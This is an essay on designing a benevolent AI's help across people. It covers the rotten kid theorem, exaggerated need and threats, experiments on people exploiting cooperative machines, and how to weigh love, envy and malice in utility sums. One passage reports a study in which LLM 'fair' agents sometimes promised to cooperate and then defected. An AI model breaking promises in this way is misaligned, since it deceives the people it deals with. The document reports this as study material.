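An AI that decides last doesn't need to know who did what for whom, but Priya must trust it to adjust its help. If she tidies the dataset, she loses 3 hours if the AI doesn't adjust and gains 1 if it does, so tidying is worthwhile only if she is more than 75% sure that it will. In a team of 1,000 people, her equal share of the 2 hours saved would be 0.002 hours, and she would have to be more than 99.9% sure. The theorem still holds in a large group, but the reward is so small that even slight doubt about the AI could outweigh it.

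The AI could instead promise Priya 5 hours of help for tidying the dataset, because the tidying saves Tom 5 hours. She would gain a net 2 hours however many colleagues she had. But the AI would have to check that she had done the work and estimate how much time it saved.

An AI that always responds to current need is a last mover, because its help can still change after people have acted. When someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, they have already learned to use one or not, and the AI takes their level of skill as given. The AI is still a last mover if it was there before its users and published a rule of helping whoever needs it most, because under that rule the amount of help depends on what people have done.

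Such an AI can encourage people to do things for one another, but it can also discourage them from learning to manage alone. Someone who never learns to use a spreadsheet may get more out of each hour of help than someone who has learned. An AI that spends its time where it does the most good will then help that person more, leaving less time for other users. In the example of the lazy child, the conflict disappeared at α = 1, but with several users it can remain even then, because the AI also cares about the users who get less help.

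The theorem hardly applies when help is plentiful. If an assistant already gives all its users as much help as they can use, it has nothing more to offer Priya for tidying the dataset. It also can't influence people who don't need its help, just as the parent had no influence over the child who started with 25 units.

An AI could decide on some kinds of help before people act and others afterward. For example, it could fix each student's tutoring hours in advance, because studying mostly affects the student, and divide its help with group projects after seeing how the work was going. But if it gave more project help to students who were behind because they hadn't studied, students would have less reason to study. To avoid this, it would have to know why each student was behind, and students might have good reason not to tell it.

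## Do people exploit a benevolent AI, and what would protect it?

An altruist that decides last can fit its help to people's circumstances, but it often has to ask them what those are. People can then get more help by lying, or by threatening to make things worse. In the Samaritan's dilemma, people who expect help actually become needier.

### False claims of need

In the earlier logarithmic example, an altruist with 80 units and an α of 0.4 gives 20 to a person who has 20, which brings the person to 40% of the total. If the person falsely claims to have nothing, the altruist thinks there are only 80 units to share and gives 40% of those, or 32. The person ends up with 52.

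Each hidden unit raises the gift by 1 − α, so a more caring altruist loses less to this lie. At α = 0.9 the gift rises only from 70 to 72 units, because the altruist was already giving away most of what it had.

When several people share an AI's help, one of them can get more by exaggerating their need, which leaves less for the others. Suppose Priya has 20 hours of work and Tom has 40. The AI has 30 hours to give and wants to leave them with equal amounts. If Priya is honest, it does 5 hours of her work and 25 of Tom's, leaving each with 15. If she says she has 30 hours of work, it does 10 hours of hers and 20 of Tom's, leaving her with 10 and Tom with 20.

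### Threats

Suppose a person will throw away 10 units of their own welfare, for example by quitting a job they need, unless an altruist pays them. Suppose also that utility is linear, so a unit is worth the same however much someone already has. With α = 0.2, the altruist maximises 0.8G + 0.2u.

- If it refuses and the person carries out the threat, its objective falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- If it pays t units, its objective falls by 0.8t because it has less and rises by 0.2t because the person has more, for a net loss of 0.6t.

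The altruist therefore pays up to 2/0.6, or about 3.3 units, though it would have given nothing without the threat. If the person threatens to destroy D units, the altruist will pay at most αD/(1 − 2α).

| α | Most it will pay to prevent a loss of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 20 |

At α = 0.4, the altruist would pay 20 units to prevent a loss of 10, because it also values the person having the money. Above 0.5, it would give everything away even without a threat. More care therefore makes an altruist more vulnerable to threats, although it also makes it less vulnerable to lies about need.

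People can also threaten to harm others. An altruist with α = 0.2 that gives everyone's utility the same weight will pay up to 333 units to stop someone from making 100 other people lose 10 units each. Such threats may also be easier to believe, since the person making them can lose much less by carrying them out.

A person who threatens only themselves may be bluffing, because once the altruist has refused, the person gains nothing by giving up 10 units. *A Strategic Altruism Model in Which Ricardian Equivalence Does Not Hold* (Kotlikoff, Razin and Rosenthal, 1988) discusses this problem for a milder threat, a child's threat to turn down a parent's gift. If the parent answers "take it or leave it", the child, who knows that the parent cares, may call the parent's bluff, or may be too proud to give in after refusing. Kotlikoff and colleagues assume that the two sides bargain, and that each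 keeps what they started with if they can't agree. Under their bargaining rule, the person who has 20 units would end up with about 46, compared with 40 if they accepted the altruist's gift.

### Refusing to pay

A known policy of refusal can remove the reason to make threats. Suppose someone demands 3 units and really will give up 10 if refused. If the altruist refuses with probability r, the threat is worth making only if 3(1 − r) is greater than 10r, so refusing about a quarter of the time is enough to deter it. Bluffers are harder to deter because, if they can back down without losing anything, any chance of getting what they demand makes the threat worth trying.

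Refusing looks worse than paying in each individual case. With α = 0.2, paying the 3 units lowers the altruist's objective by 1.8. If the altruist refuses and the person carries out the threat, its objective falls by 2, and the person ends up 13 units worse off than if the altruist had paid. But suppose that paying would attract ten threats a year and refusing would attract only one, from someone the policy doesn't deter. Paying then lowers the altruist's objective by 18 a year, compared with 2 for refusing.

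An altruist that decides case by case will give in, so it needs to commit to a policy of refusing. The temptation to give in grows with α. At α = 0.4, handing over 3 units lowers the altruist's utility by only 0.6, while refusing lowers it by 4.

Someone who threatens to harm themselves and then does so may have been in distress rather than bargaining, and may have known nothing about the AI's policy. An AI can allow for this by giving anyone who makes a threat the same help it would give a person in the same condition who hadn't made one. Making a threat then gains nothing, and people in distress still get help. But the AI has to judge each person's condition, so people could still exploit it by falsely claiming need.

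### When altruists do worse than selfish people

Bernheim and Stark argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988) that altruism can leave everyone in a family worse off. Altruists are easy to exploit, and their reluctance to punish people who break agreements makes those agreements hard to enforce. An altruist may even do something undesirable to discourage others from exploiting them later.

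*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives an example of the problem with punishment. Two people repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Two selfish people can keep cooperating by threatening to defect forever after any defection, as long as each values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

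Now suppose both have an altruism weight of 0.3.

- Against someone who cooperates, defecting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and cooperating is worth 6, so each is tempted to defect.
- Against someone who defects, cooperating is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and defecting is worth 2, so neither wants to carry out the punishment.

Two people with an α between 0.2 and 0.4 care too little about each other to cooperate without a threat, and too much for the threat to be believable. Above that range they would cooperate without threats, and below it the threat would be believable. The range depends on the payoffs. If the payoffs were 8 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, two people who were patient enough could cooperate at any α. Alger and Weibull consider only this one form of punishment, so they don't rule out cooperation by other means.

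An exploited altruist isn't always worse off by its own standards. In the example, the altruist who cooperates with a defector gets no material payoff but prefers this to mutual defection. *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Dughera and colleagues, 2020) finds that altruists exploited by egoists can still feel better off than they would in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How people treat cooperative machines

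In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people exploit cooperative AIs more than cooperative humans. They ran nine experiments with 1,975 participants, who each played one game for money against an anonymous person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people did in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player can then either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Taking the 100 points earns the second player an extra 60 cents. When a human had trusted them, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did when an AI had trusted them.

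| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last choice) | 43% | 22% |

Distrust doesn't explain these results. In the Trust game, 79% of second players expected a human to cooperate and 83% expected an AI to. Players' expectations of humans and AIs were also similar in the other games where the experimenters asked about them.

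People seem to have exploited AIs mainly when it earned them more points, so a desire to beat machines doesn't seem to explain the results either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of the 100 they would get by cooperating. People cooperated with AIs in that game almost as often as with humans, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

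In the Reciprocity game, the second player takes a risk purely to benefit the first, who can then split four stars equally or keep them all. People who kept all four felt much less guilty when the other player was an AI.

The Trust game provides the strongest evidence. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with new descriptions of the AI and again found exploitation. When they repeated Chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than before. They attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

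It is also debatable whether taking points from an AI is unfair, since the AI can't spend them. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. But in some of the repeated Trust games, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and people still exploited it. People may care more about a specific beneficiary than about an institution. If so, an AI could discourage Priya from exaggerating by telling her that Tom would get less help.

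### Later experiments

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that many studies have found people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. It concludes that people may feel little obligation to cooperate with a machine even when they expect it to cooperate.

The penalty differs between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. People who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7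 in the United States. These results are good evidence that exploitation was weaker in Japan than in the United States, though they don't rule out some exploitation in Japan. The researchers collected the Japanese data in 2021, before chatbots were widespread, so attitudes may have changed since.

How the AI behaves also matters. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging messages with their partners. Some played with other people and some with one of three kinds of AI agent. One always cooperated, one was selfish, and a "fair" one balanced its own interest with the common interest.

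People who knew they were playing with fair agents cooperated about as often as people playing with one another. They cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated, and less still with selfish ones. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, so they had no reason to fear a partner's revenge. They may instead have learned what to expect from that kind of agent.

Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, which makes them an awkward model for an honest AI. Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. But this is only a correlation, and the agents also differed in other ways. An agent that openly made its cooperation conditional might do as well without breaking promises, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

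*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tried changing the incentives. Nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Players could put tokens into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In some groups, the experimenters told each player that the other three were machines. All the players were actually human, so machine behaviour couldn't explain any difference between these groups and the others.

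| What players could do after each round | Tokens by which contributions were lower with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and they didn't see individual contributions | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Reward one another | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish one another | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish one another | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could use both. People who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after earning two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped when punishment was also possible. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the threat of punishment may have mattered more than actual punishment. Makovi and colleagues caution that they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

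A very altruistic AI could have trouble making punishment a real possibility, for the reason Bernheim and Stark give. It would prefer not to punish when the time came, so people would have to believe it had committed to punishing.

### Does an AI's kindness spread?

These experiments study what people do over a few minutes. Two theoretical papers examine much longer periods, in which people copy one another or cooperative people become more or less common.

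Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, model a population of humans and AIs who play the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Samaritan" AIs cooperate with everyone. "Discriminatory" AIs cooperate only with people who cooperate, and in the main analysis they recognise these people perfectly. A human A who compares themselves with B copies B's behaviour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(B's payoff − A's payoff)))

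where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0 people copy at random half the time, while at a high β they nearly always copy whoever is doing better.

Suppose there are 100 humans, half of whom cooperate, and 100 AIs. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. With Samaritan AIs, a human cooperator earns about 1.02 less per encounter than a human defector, because the AIs help both. With Discriminatory AIs, the cooperator earns about 0.49 more. But Samaritan AIs also give people 100 more cooperators to copy. The table shows how many people switch to cooperation, on average, for each person who switches to defection.

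| β | Samaritan AIs | Discriminatory AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.24 | 3.4 |

Samaritans promote more cooperation when people respond weakly to payoffs (low β), which Booker and colleagues interpret as a slow-moving society where people resist change. Discriminatory AIs do better when people respond strongly. The Samaritans' advantage depends on assuming that people copy them as they copy other humans but never copy Discriminatory AIs. Karpus and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people would follow a machine's example, though their one-off games don't test this directly.

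*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies AIs that act for people. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate on their behalf, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. The other side can see this choice. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect the other side to. In one example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get personal satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate.

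Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI they all defect, because they can't recognise one another and cooperating is worth the risk only if they make up at least half the population. With AI, 70% of them choose the moral AI, which shows others that cooperating with them is safe. Everybody earned 1 without AI, but now conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12.

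Everyone gains at first, but selfish people gain more because they can defect against users of the moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that people with higher material payoffs become more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40%, where it would have stayed without AI, to one sixth. At that point nobody wants the moral AI, and everybody defects again.

People can do better if they may refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. Everyone might then choose the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people would go along because otherwise no one would deal with them. Everyone would earn 3, and conditional cooperators would stop dwindling. But the model also has equilibria in which selfish people still do better, so a right to refuse helps only if enough people expect others to use it this way.

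The two models differ mainly in who bears the loss from an AI's kindness. In Booker and colleagues' model, the number of AIs is fixed, so Samaritans keep setting an example however much people exploit them. In Ao and Wu's model, the moral AI's user bears the loss, and the AI disappears when people stop choosing it. Exploitation therefore affects which behaviour people copy in the first model and which preferences survive in the second. The models agree more closely when β is high, because Samaritan AIs then fail too. A publicly funded AI meant to help everyone is more like a Samaritan, while a personal assistant that bargains for its user is more like Ao and Wu's moral AI.

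### Defences and people in real need

Every defence against exploitation risks denying help to someone who needs it. The trade-off is clearest with verification. Suppose the altruist with 80 units checks 40% of people who claim to have nothing, and gives nothing to anyone who fails. A person who hides 20 units ends up with 52 if the altruist doesn't check them and 20 if it does. That is 39.2 on average, slightly less than the 40 they would end up with if they were honest.

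But checks are sometimes wrong. Someone who lost their home in a flood may also have lost the documents that would prove it. If people who really have nothing fail the check 5% of the time, 2% of them get no help. The altruist could guarantee claimants 10 units whatever the check shows, but lying would then be less risky, and the altruist would have to check 55% of claims to deter it.

| Altruist's rule | What a person with nothing ends up with | What a person who hides 20 units ends up with, on average |
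|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | 32 | 52 |
| Check 40% | 32, but 0 for 2% of people | 39.2 |
| Check 55%, guarantee 10 | 32, but 10 for 2.75% of people | 39.9 |
| Give everyone 20 | 20 | 40 |

Under the last rule, the AI commits to a fixed gift. Neither lies nor threats can change the gift, and the rule requires no checks. The drawback is that everyone who has nothing gets 20 units instead of 32. Keeping the gift separate from other kinds of commitment would also help, because a promise to cooperate whatever the other side does, like the one a moral AI makes, invites exploitation.

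Conditional help, like that given by Discriminatory AIs, rewards people for how they treat others. It works badly for people who can't contribute, because someone too ill to help their colleagues may look just like someone who chooses not to. Conditions can also become paternalistic if the AI rewards people for living as it thinks they should. Requiring Priya to be honest about her workload protects Tom, but requiring her to exercise before she gets help does not.

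Giving an AI the right to refuse does less harm when people have other options. If a business turns away a customer whose agent is untrustworthy, the customer can find another business or change agents. Ao and Wu assume that either kind of AI is free, so nobody in their model is shut out because they can't afford the moral one. If an AI is someone's only source of food or of medical advice, its refusal leaves them without it, and people in great need are likely to have the fewest alternatives.

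The best defence depends on how scarce the help is. If answering another question takes an AI almost no resources, it can reasonably believe people who may be exaggerating their need, because wrongly refusing honest people would do more harm than catching the exaggerators would prevent. Checks are easier to justify for scarce things, such as money or a human expert's time, where a false claim takes help from someone else. Even then, guaranteeing everyone a basic amount without checks would protect people who can't prove their need.

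## How should an AI count people's care for one another?

Most of the people in the examples so far have cared only about what happens to themselves. Real people also care about their children, friends and rivals, so an AI that gives weight to one person's utility indirectly gives weight to everyone that person loves or hates. If the AI adds up several people's utilities, it may count some people more than once.

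### Two people who care about each other

Let x stand for a person's private utility, which is what they get from their own consumption. Suppose A and B each add a fraction of the other's overall utility to their own:

u_A = x_A + a·u_B

u_B = x_B + b·u_A

Substituting the second equation into the first, and vice versa, gives

u_A = (x_A + a·x_B)/(1 − ab)

u_B = (x_B + b·x_A)/(1 − ab)

When a and b are both 0.5, u_A is 1.33x_A + 0.67x_B. We can reach the same answer step by step. One more unit for A raises A's utility by 1. Because B cares about A, B's utility rises by 0.5, which raises A's by another 0.25, then B's by 0.125, and so on. In total, A gains 1.33 and B gains 0.67.

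The steps shrink only if ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 1, every step is as large as the one before, and the utilities grow without limit. If both are 2, the equations have the solution u_A = −(x_A + 2x_B)/3, which Ray and Vohra (2020) call absurd in *Games of Love and Hate*. It implies that two people who enjoy their consumption and love each other would both be better off with less of it. Some systems have several solutions. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1, and even an AI that knew everything about their consumption couldn't tell which.

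*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when a system like this gives each person one definite ranking of outcomes. The well-behaved systems are those with a "dominant diagonal", meaning roughly that, in suitable units, each person's utility depends more on their own part than on everyone else's utility combined. For two people, this means that ab is less than 1. A can therefore care a great deal about B (a = 3) as long as B cares little about A (b = 0.2).

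In large groups, even slight concern can break the condition. If 100 people each give every other person's utility a weight of 0.01, each person's weights on others add up to 0.99. The equations still have a sensible solution, but one more unit of private utility for anybody raises the sum of everyone's utilities by 100. At a weight of 0.011, each person's weights add up to more than 1, and there is no sensible solution.

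The weights can also be negative. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) uses the same condition, ab < 1, for both love and hate. The condition limits how strongly two people can love each other or hate each other. If one loves and the other hates, ab is negative, so the condition always holds.

They also show that a planner who understood the whole network of feelings couldn't make everyone better off if people's choices affect others only through the chooser's own wellbeing. Suppose Bob doesn't mind whether Alice plays the piano or paints, and only wants her to be happy. Alice already picks whatever makes her happiest, so an AI has nothing to correct. This result doesn't cover gifts or shared budgets, where one person's choice directly changes what another has.

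### Nobody cares about C

Now add a third person, C, who cares about nobody and whom nobody cares about. A and B still give each other's utility a weight of 0.5. The sum of the three utilities is

u_A + u_B + u_C = 2x_A + 2x_B + x_C

An AI that maximises this sum counts a unit of private utility for A or B twice as heavily as a unit for C. If it has 100 units of a resource to divide and private utilities are logarithmic, it gives 40 each to A and B and 20 to C. If A and B raise their weights to 0.9, their private utility counts ten times as much as C's, and C gets fewer than 5 units of the resource.

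Caring about others doesn't help C either. If C starts to weight A's utility at 0.5, while A and B still don't care about C, the AI gives A 44 units, B 39 and C 17. C wants A to do well, but would have kept half of the 100 units if given the choice.

Part of this problem comes from how we write the equations. A's choices depend only on how much weight A gives B's private utility relative to A's own. Here, A gives B's half as much weight. We can describe the same A and B in at least three ways.

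| How we write each one's utility | Written out | Weight of A or B in the sum | C's share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own private utility + half of the other's overall utility | 1.33 own + 0.67 other's | 2 | 20 |
| Own private utility + half of the other's private utility | 1 own + 0.5 other's | 1.5 | 25 |
| Half own private utility + half of the other's overall utility | 0.67 own + 0.33 other's | 1 | 33.3 |

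A and B would make the same choices in all three rows, so watching them can't tell an AI which row to use.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) uses the third form, in which each person's weights add up to 1. This rules out the explosive cases and treats C fairly here. But suppose A puts half the weight on B, while B and C put all of theirs on themselves. The sum is then 0.5x_A + 1.5x_B + x_C, and the AI gives A 17 units, B 50 and C 33. C still gets a third, but A gets less because A cares about B.

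Simon and colleagues report an objection by David Bell and Ralph Keeney, who think that including another person's overall utility counts some benefits twice. Simon and colleagues answer that we can solve the equations directly instead of following an endless series of steps. This gives each person a definite ranking, which is enough for their purposes because they don't try to find the best outcome for society. But it doesn't answer the objection for an AI that adds the rankings up, because the weights of 2, 2 and 1 came from solving the equations correctly.

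### Counting costs as well as benefits

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) argues that we should add up only people's private valuations, meaning what each would pay for their own benefit. In its example, Alice and Bob can rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The extra rent is $250. The benefits come to $300 if we count what they would pay for each other's rooms, and to $200 if we don't.

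If they take the apartment and split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each loses $25 privately, and knowing the other has lost $25 too makes it worse. The total of $300 is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but leaves out her concern about his share of the rent. When we include both, they should take the apartment only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of their private valuations.

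If private valuations add up to more than a project costs, we can divide the cost so that everyone gains privately. Anyone who cares about the others, and wants for them what they want for themselves, then gains on their behalf as well. Bergstrom first made this argument in 1982 for small changes, and a later version also covers large ones.

The argument also applies to A, B and C. Suppose a project gives A 10 units of private utility and takes 12 from C, and people can transfer utility to one another like money. The sum that includes care rises by 20 − 12 = 8, so the AI goes ahead. But A and B can't compensate C and both still gain. They would have to hand over 12 units after gaining only 10, and since their combined overall utility is twice their combined private utility, at least one of them would end up worse off. The AI would correctly reject the project if it counted only private utility.

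Bergstrom's argument is about the narrower question of whether everyone could gain, so it doesn't settle who should get a unit that only one person can have. To give A and C equal weight in that choice, we need the further premise that being loved doesn't entitle a person to more.

Bergstrom cites an objection by the economist Michael Hanemann, who thinks a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. B does want A to have the unit, and nobody else wants C to have it. If utility measured happiness, and we knew that happiness spread from A to B, giving the unit to A might do more good. But if utility only represents preferences, the table shows that the extra weight on A depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. And even if the happiness were real, C would get less because C is alone, which seems unfair.

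An AI that learns by asking people has to choose its questions carefully. If it asks Alice what she would pay for the larger apartment, she will answer $150. If it asks what she would pay for the benefit to herself, or what she would pay if Bob had to pay the same, she will answer $100. The difference can be much larger for public projects. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, described by Bergstrom, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

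For some goods the two parts are hard to separate. People will pay to increase the number of whooping cranes even if they never expect to see one. Bergstrom suggests asking people to name the largest tax increase they would accept for themselves and people like them, instead of what they would give if the cranes depended on their contribution alone.

### People who care only about others' safety

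Bergstrom's result requires that Alice cares about Bob's money as much as his lounge. Suppose instead that each gives the other's benefits a weight of s and the other's payments a weight of m. If they split the extra rent equally, the most they should pay is

$200 × (1 + s)/(1 + m)

| Weight on the other's benefit (s) | Weight on the other's payments (m) | Highest acceptable extra rent |
|---|---|---|
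| 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $240 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $300 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | $167 |

The third row matches a result in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991). Governments estimate the value of preventing a death partly from what people would pay to reduce risks. The paper shows, within a utilitarian framework, that these estimates should include the full amount people would pay for others' safety if, and only if, safety is the only part of others' lives that people care about.

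Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to more kinds of concern. As *Estimating An Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* explains, ignoring altruism makes the value of a life too low if people care more about others' survival than about others' wealth, and too high if the reverse is true. Jones-Lee found no data that would show which people care about more. Brady, in *The Value of Human Life*, criticises government agencies for ignoring what people would pay to reduce other people's risks, but how much those payments should add to the value of a life depends on this missing evidence.

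Caring only about another person's safety is paternalistic, because it ignores what they would rather do with the money. But it is also one of the carer's own preferences, so an AI that wants to respect everybody's preferences seems to have reasons both to count it and to ignore it. Suppose a safety device for Alice costs $120. It is worth $100 to her, and Bob would pay $50 to make her safer. If Bob contributes $30, Alice pays $90 for something worth $100 to her, and both gain. If the AI spends $120 of Alice's money because Bob is worried, she loses $20 by her own valuation. The AI should therefore treat Bob's concern as a reason for Bob to pay, not as a reason to spend Alice's money.

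### When private valuations reject a good project

A project that passes Bergstrom's test can always benefit everyone, but a project that fails it might also be able to. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, calls it a "selfish test error" when a project that could benefit everyone fails, and traces the error to the way people's valuations of public goods depend on the distribution of income.

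Suppose Eli has 10 units of money and his neighbour Dana has 100, and both get logarithmic utility from money. A lift in their building would cost 8 units and raise Eli's utility by 1. Dana doesn't need it, but she gives Eli's utility a weight of 0.1.

Eli would pay at most 6.3 units, because that would leave him with 3.7, and ln 3.7 is about 1 less than ln 10. Private valuations therefore add up to 6.3, which is less than the cost of 8, so the lift fails the test. But Dana would pay up to 9.5 units for Eli's sake, so both are better off if she pays the whole 8.

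We can't explain this by supposing that Dana should already have given Eli money, because when there is no lift for him to spend it on, giving him even one unit would slightly lower her overall utility.

The error depends on the size of the project. A hundredth of the benefit would be worth about 0.1 units to Eli and cost 0.08, so a very small version would pass. The full lift fails because Eli's money would run low as he paid for it. If he had 100 units of his own, he would pay up to 63. Flores shows that the error disappears if people's private utilities are transferable, meaning roughly that moving money between people never changes total utility. Bergstrom needed a similar condition for the rotten kid theorem.

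An AI that added private utilities instead of amounts of money would approve the lift, because Eli gains 1 and Dana loses only 0.08. But it would have to compare one person's utility with another's, which the test in money was meant to avoid.

Even this AI could go wrong when several people care about the same person. Suppose three neighbours each give C's private utility a weight of 0.5. If each gives up 0.4 units, C gains 1 in total and the other 0.2 is lost in delivery. The sum of private utilities falls by 0.2, so an AI that maximised this sum would refuse to help. Yet each neighbour gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 overall, and C gains 1. The AI would violate the Pareto principle by rejecting a transfer that all four people want.

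The solution is to use private utilities to decide how much help each person gets from the AI, and then let people act on their care for one another. A can give part of her share to B. The AI can also help the neighbours organise their gift. None of them would give 0.4 units alone, because C would get only 0.33, which the giver would value at 0.17, but each might agree to give if the others did. People's care then affects what they do with their own resources without reducing C's share of the AI's help.

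### Envy and malice

Negative weights cause a more serious problem. Suppose some people each subtract half of C's utility from their own, and an AI adds up everyone's utilities. If one person does this, an extra unit of utility for C raises the total by only half a unit. If two people do it, the total doesn't change. If three do it, the total falls by half a unit, so the AI would take things away from C even if it had to destroy the things it took.

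John Harsanyi, known for a theorem that supports adding up people's utilities, argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that we should leave preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. He excluded these even when they were a person's "true" preferences, the ones the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He otherwise treated true preferences as the final test of what was good for someone.

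His reason was that our obligations to other people come from goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community and their other interests count, but their hostile feelings don't.

A designer who wants an AI to satisfy human preferences has to decide whether to adopt a rule like this. Russell's first principle for assistance games makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective, and that principle alone doesn't distinguish malicious preferences from others.

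Excluding malice also matters for an AI that serves only one person. Suppose its principal subtracts half of a rival's utility from their own, and the AI can accept a deal that gives the principal 10 units and the rival 25. The AI would refuse because 10 − 12.5 is negative, even though both sides would gain if the spite were left out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, spiteful agents are more likely to enter damaging conflicts than to settle peacefully. An AI with no spite of its own could behave the same way by faithfully serving a spiteful principal.

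### Is excluding malice paternalistic?

An AI that ignores someone's malice overrules one of their preferences, and it can't justify this as correcting a mistake, since Harsanyi's rule applies to well-informed people too. But the preference is about how someone else's life should go. A non-paternalist follows each person's ranking of outcomes for their own life, so if A wants C to suffer, C's ranking is the one that counts. Ignoring A's malice is therefore a matter of fairness between A and C.

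We can check an AI's motive for preventing cruelty by considering a case with no victim. Suppose A enjoys a game in which he torments an imaginary person. An AI that steps in only to protect real people would let him play. If it stops him because cruelty is bad for his character, it is deciding for him what is good for him.

Harsanyi's rule removes only antisocial preferences, so the affection between A and B stays in the sum and still reduces C's share. An AI that counts only private valuations leaves out both love and hate, so it doesn't need to decide which feelings are good. Love can still have an effect, because people can give to those they love and the recipients will usually accept, but malice has much less effect because its victims don't agree to it.

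An AI that leaves out these feelings should still count the losses that often come with them. If C's success means that A loses a job, A's dislike of C may look like envy, but the lost income is a private loss and the AI should count it. Resentment is often a response to a real wrong. If C cheated A out of money, the AI has reasons to help A recover it and to discourage C from cheating again, and neither reason depends on A's wish to see C suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly distinguishes spite from punishing people who break norms for some further purpose.

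Harsanyi recognised that drawing this line was hard. He cited the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we should respect only legitimate interests, but noted that Nelson had no clear test for which interests were legitimate. Private valuation provides a test for most cases. If we change only how well C is doing and keep everything in A's own life the same, we ignore any difference this makes to A's ranking.

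The test is hardest to apply when feelings about other people change a person's own life. Suppose A lies awake because C got a promotion. The lost sleep is a private loss, but if the AI counted it against the promotion, people could hold others back by envying them more. The AI could instead help A sleep and leave the promotion alone. Not counting the lost sleep is harder to accept when the cause is love. If B lies awake because A is ill, curing A may be the best way to help B, but an AI that treated A first for this reason would make C, who is also ill, wait longer because nobody was lying awake over C.

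## How can one AI care for many people who disagree?

An AI that counts only people's private valuations still needs a rule for combining them when people want different things. Suppose Ann and Bob share an AI that plans a holiday they will take together. The table shows how much each of them values four plans, measured with gambles on a scale from 0 for their worst plan to 1 for their best.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Sum |
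|---|---|---|---|
| X: mountains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y: lake | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Z: city | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| W: staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

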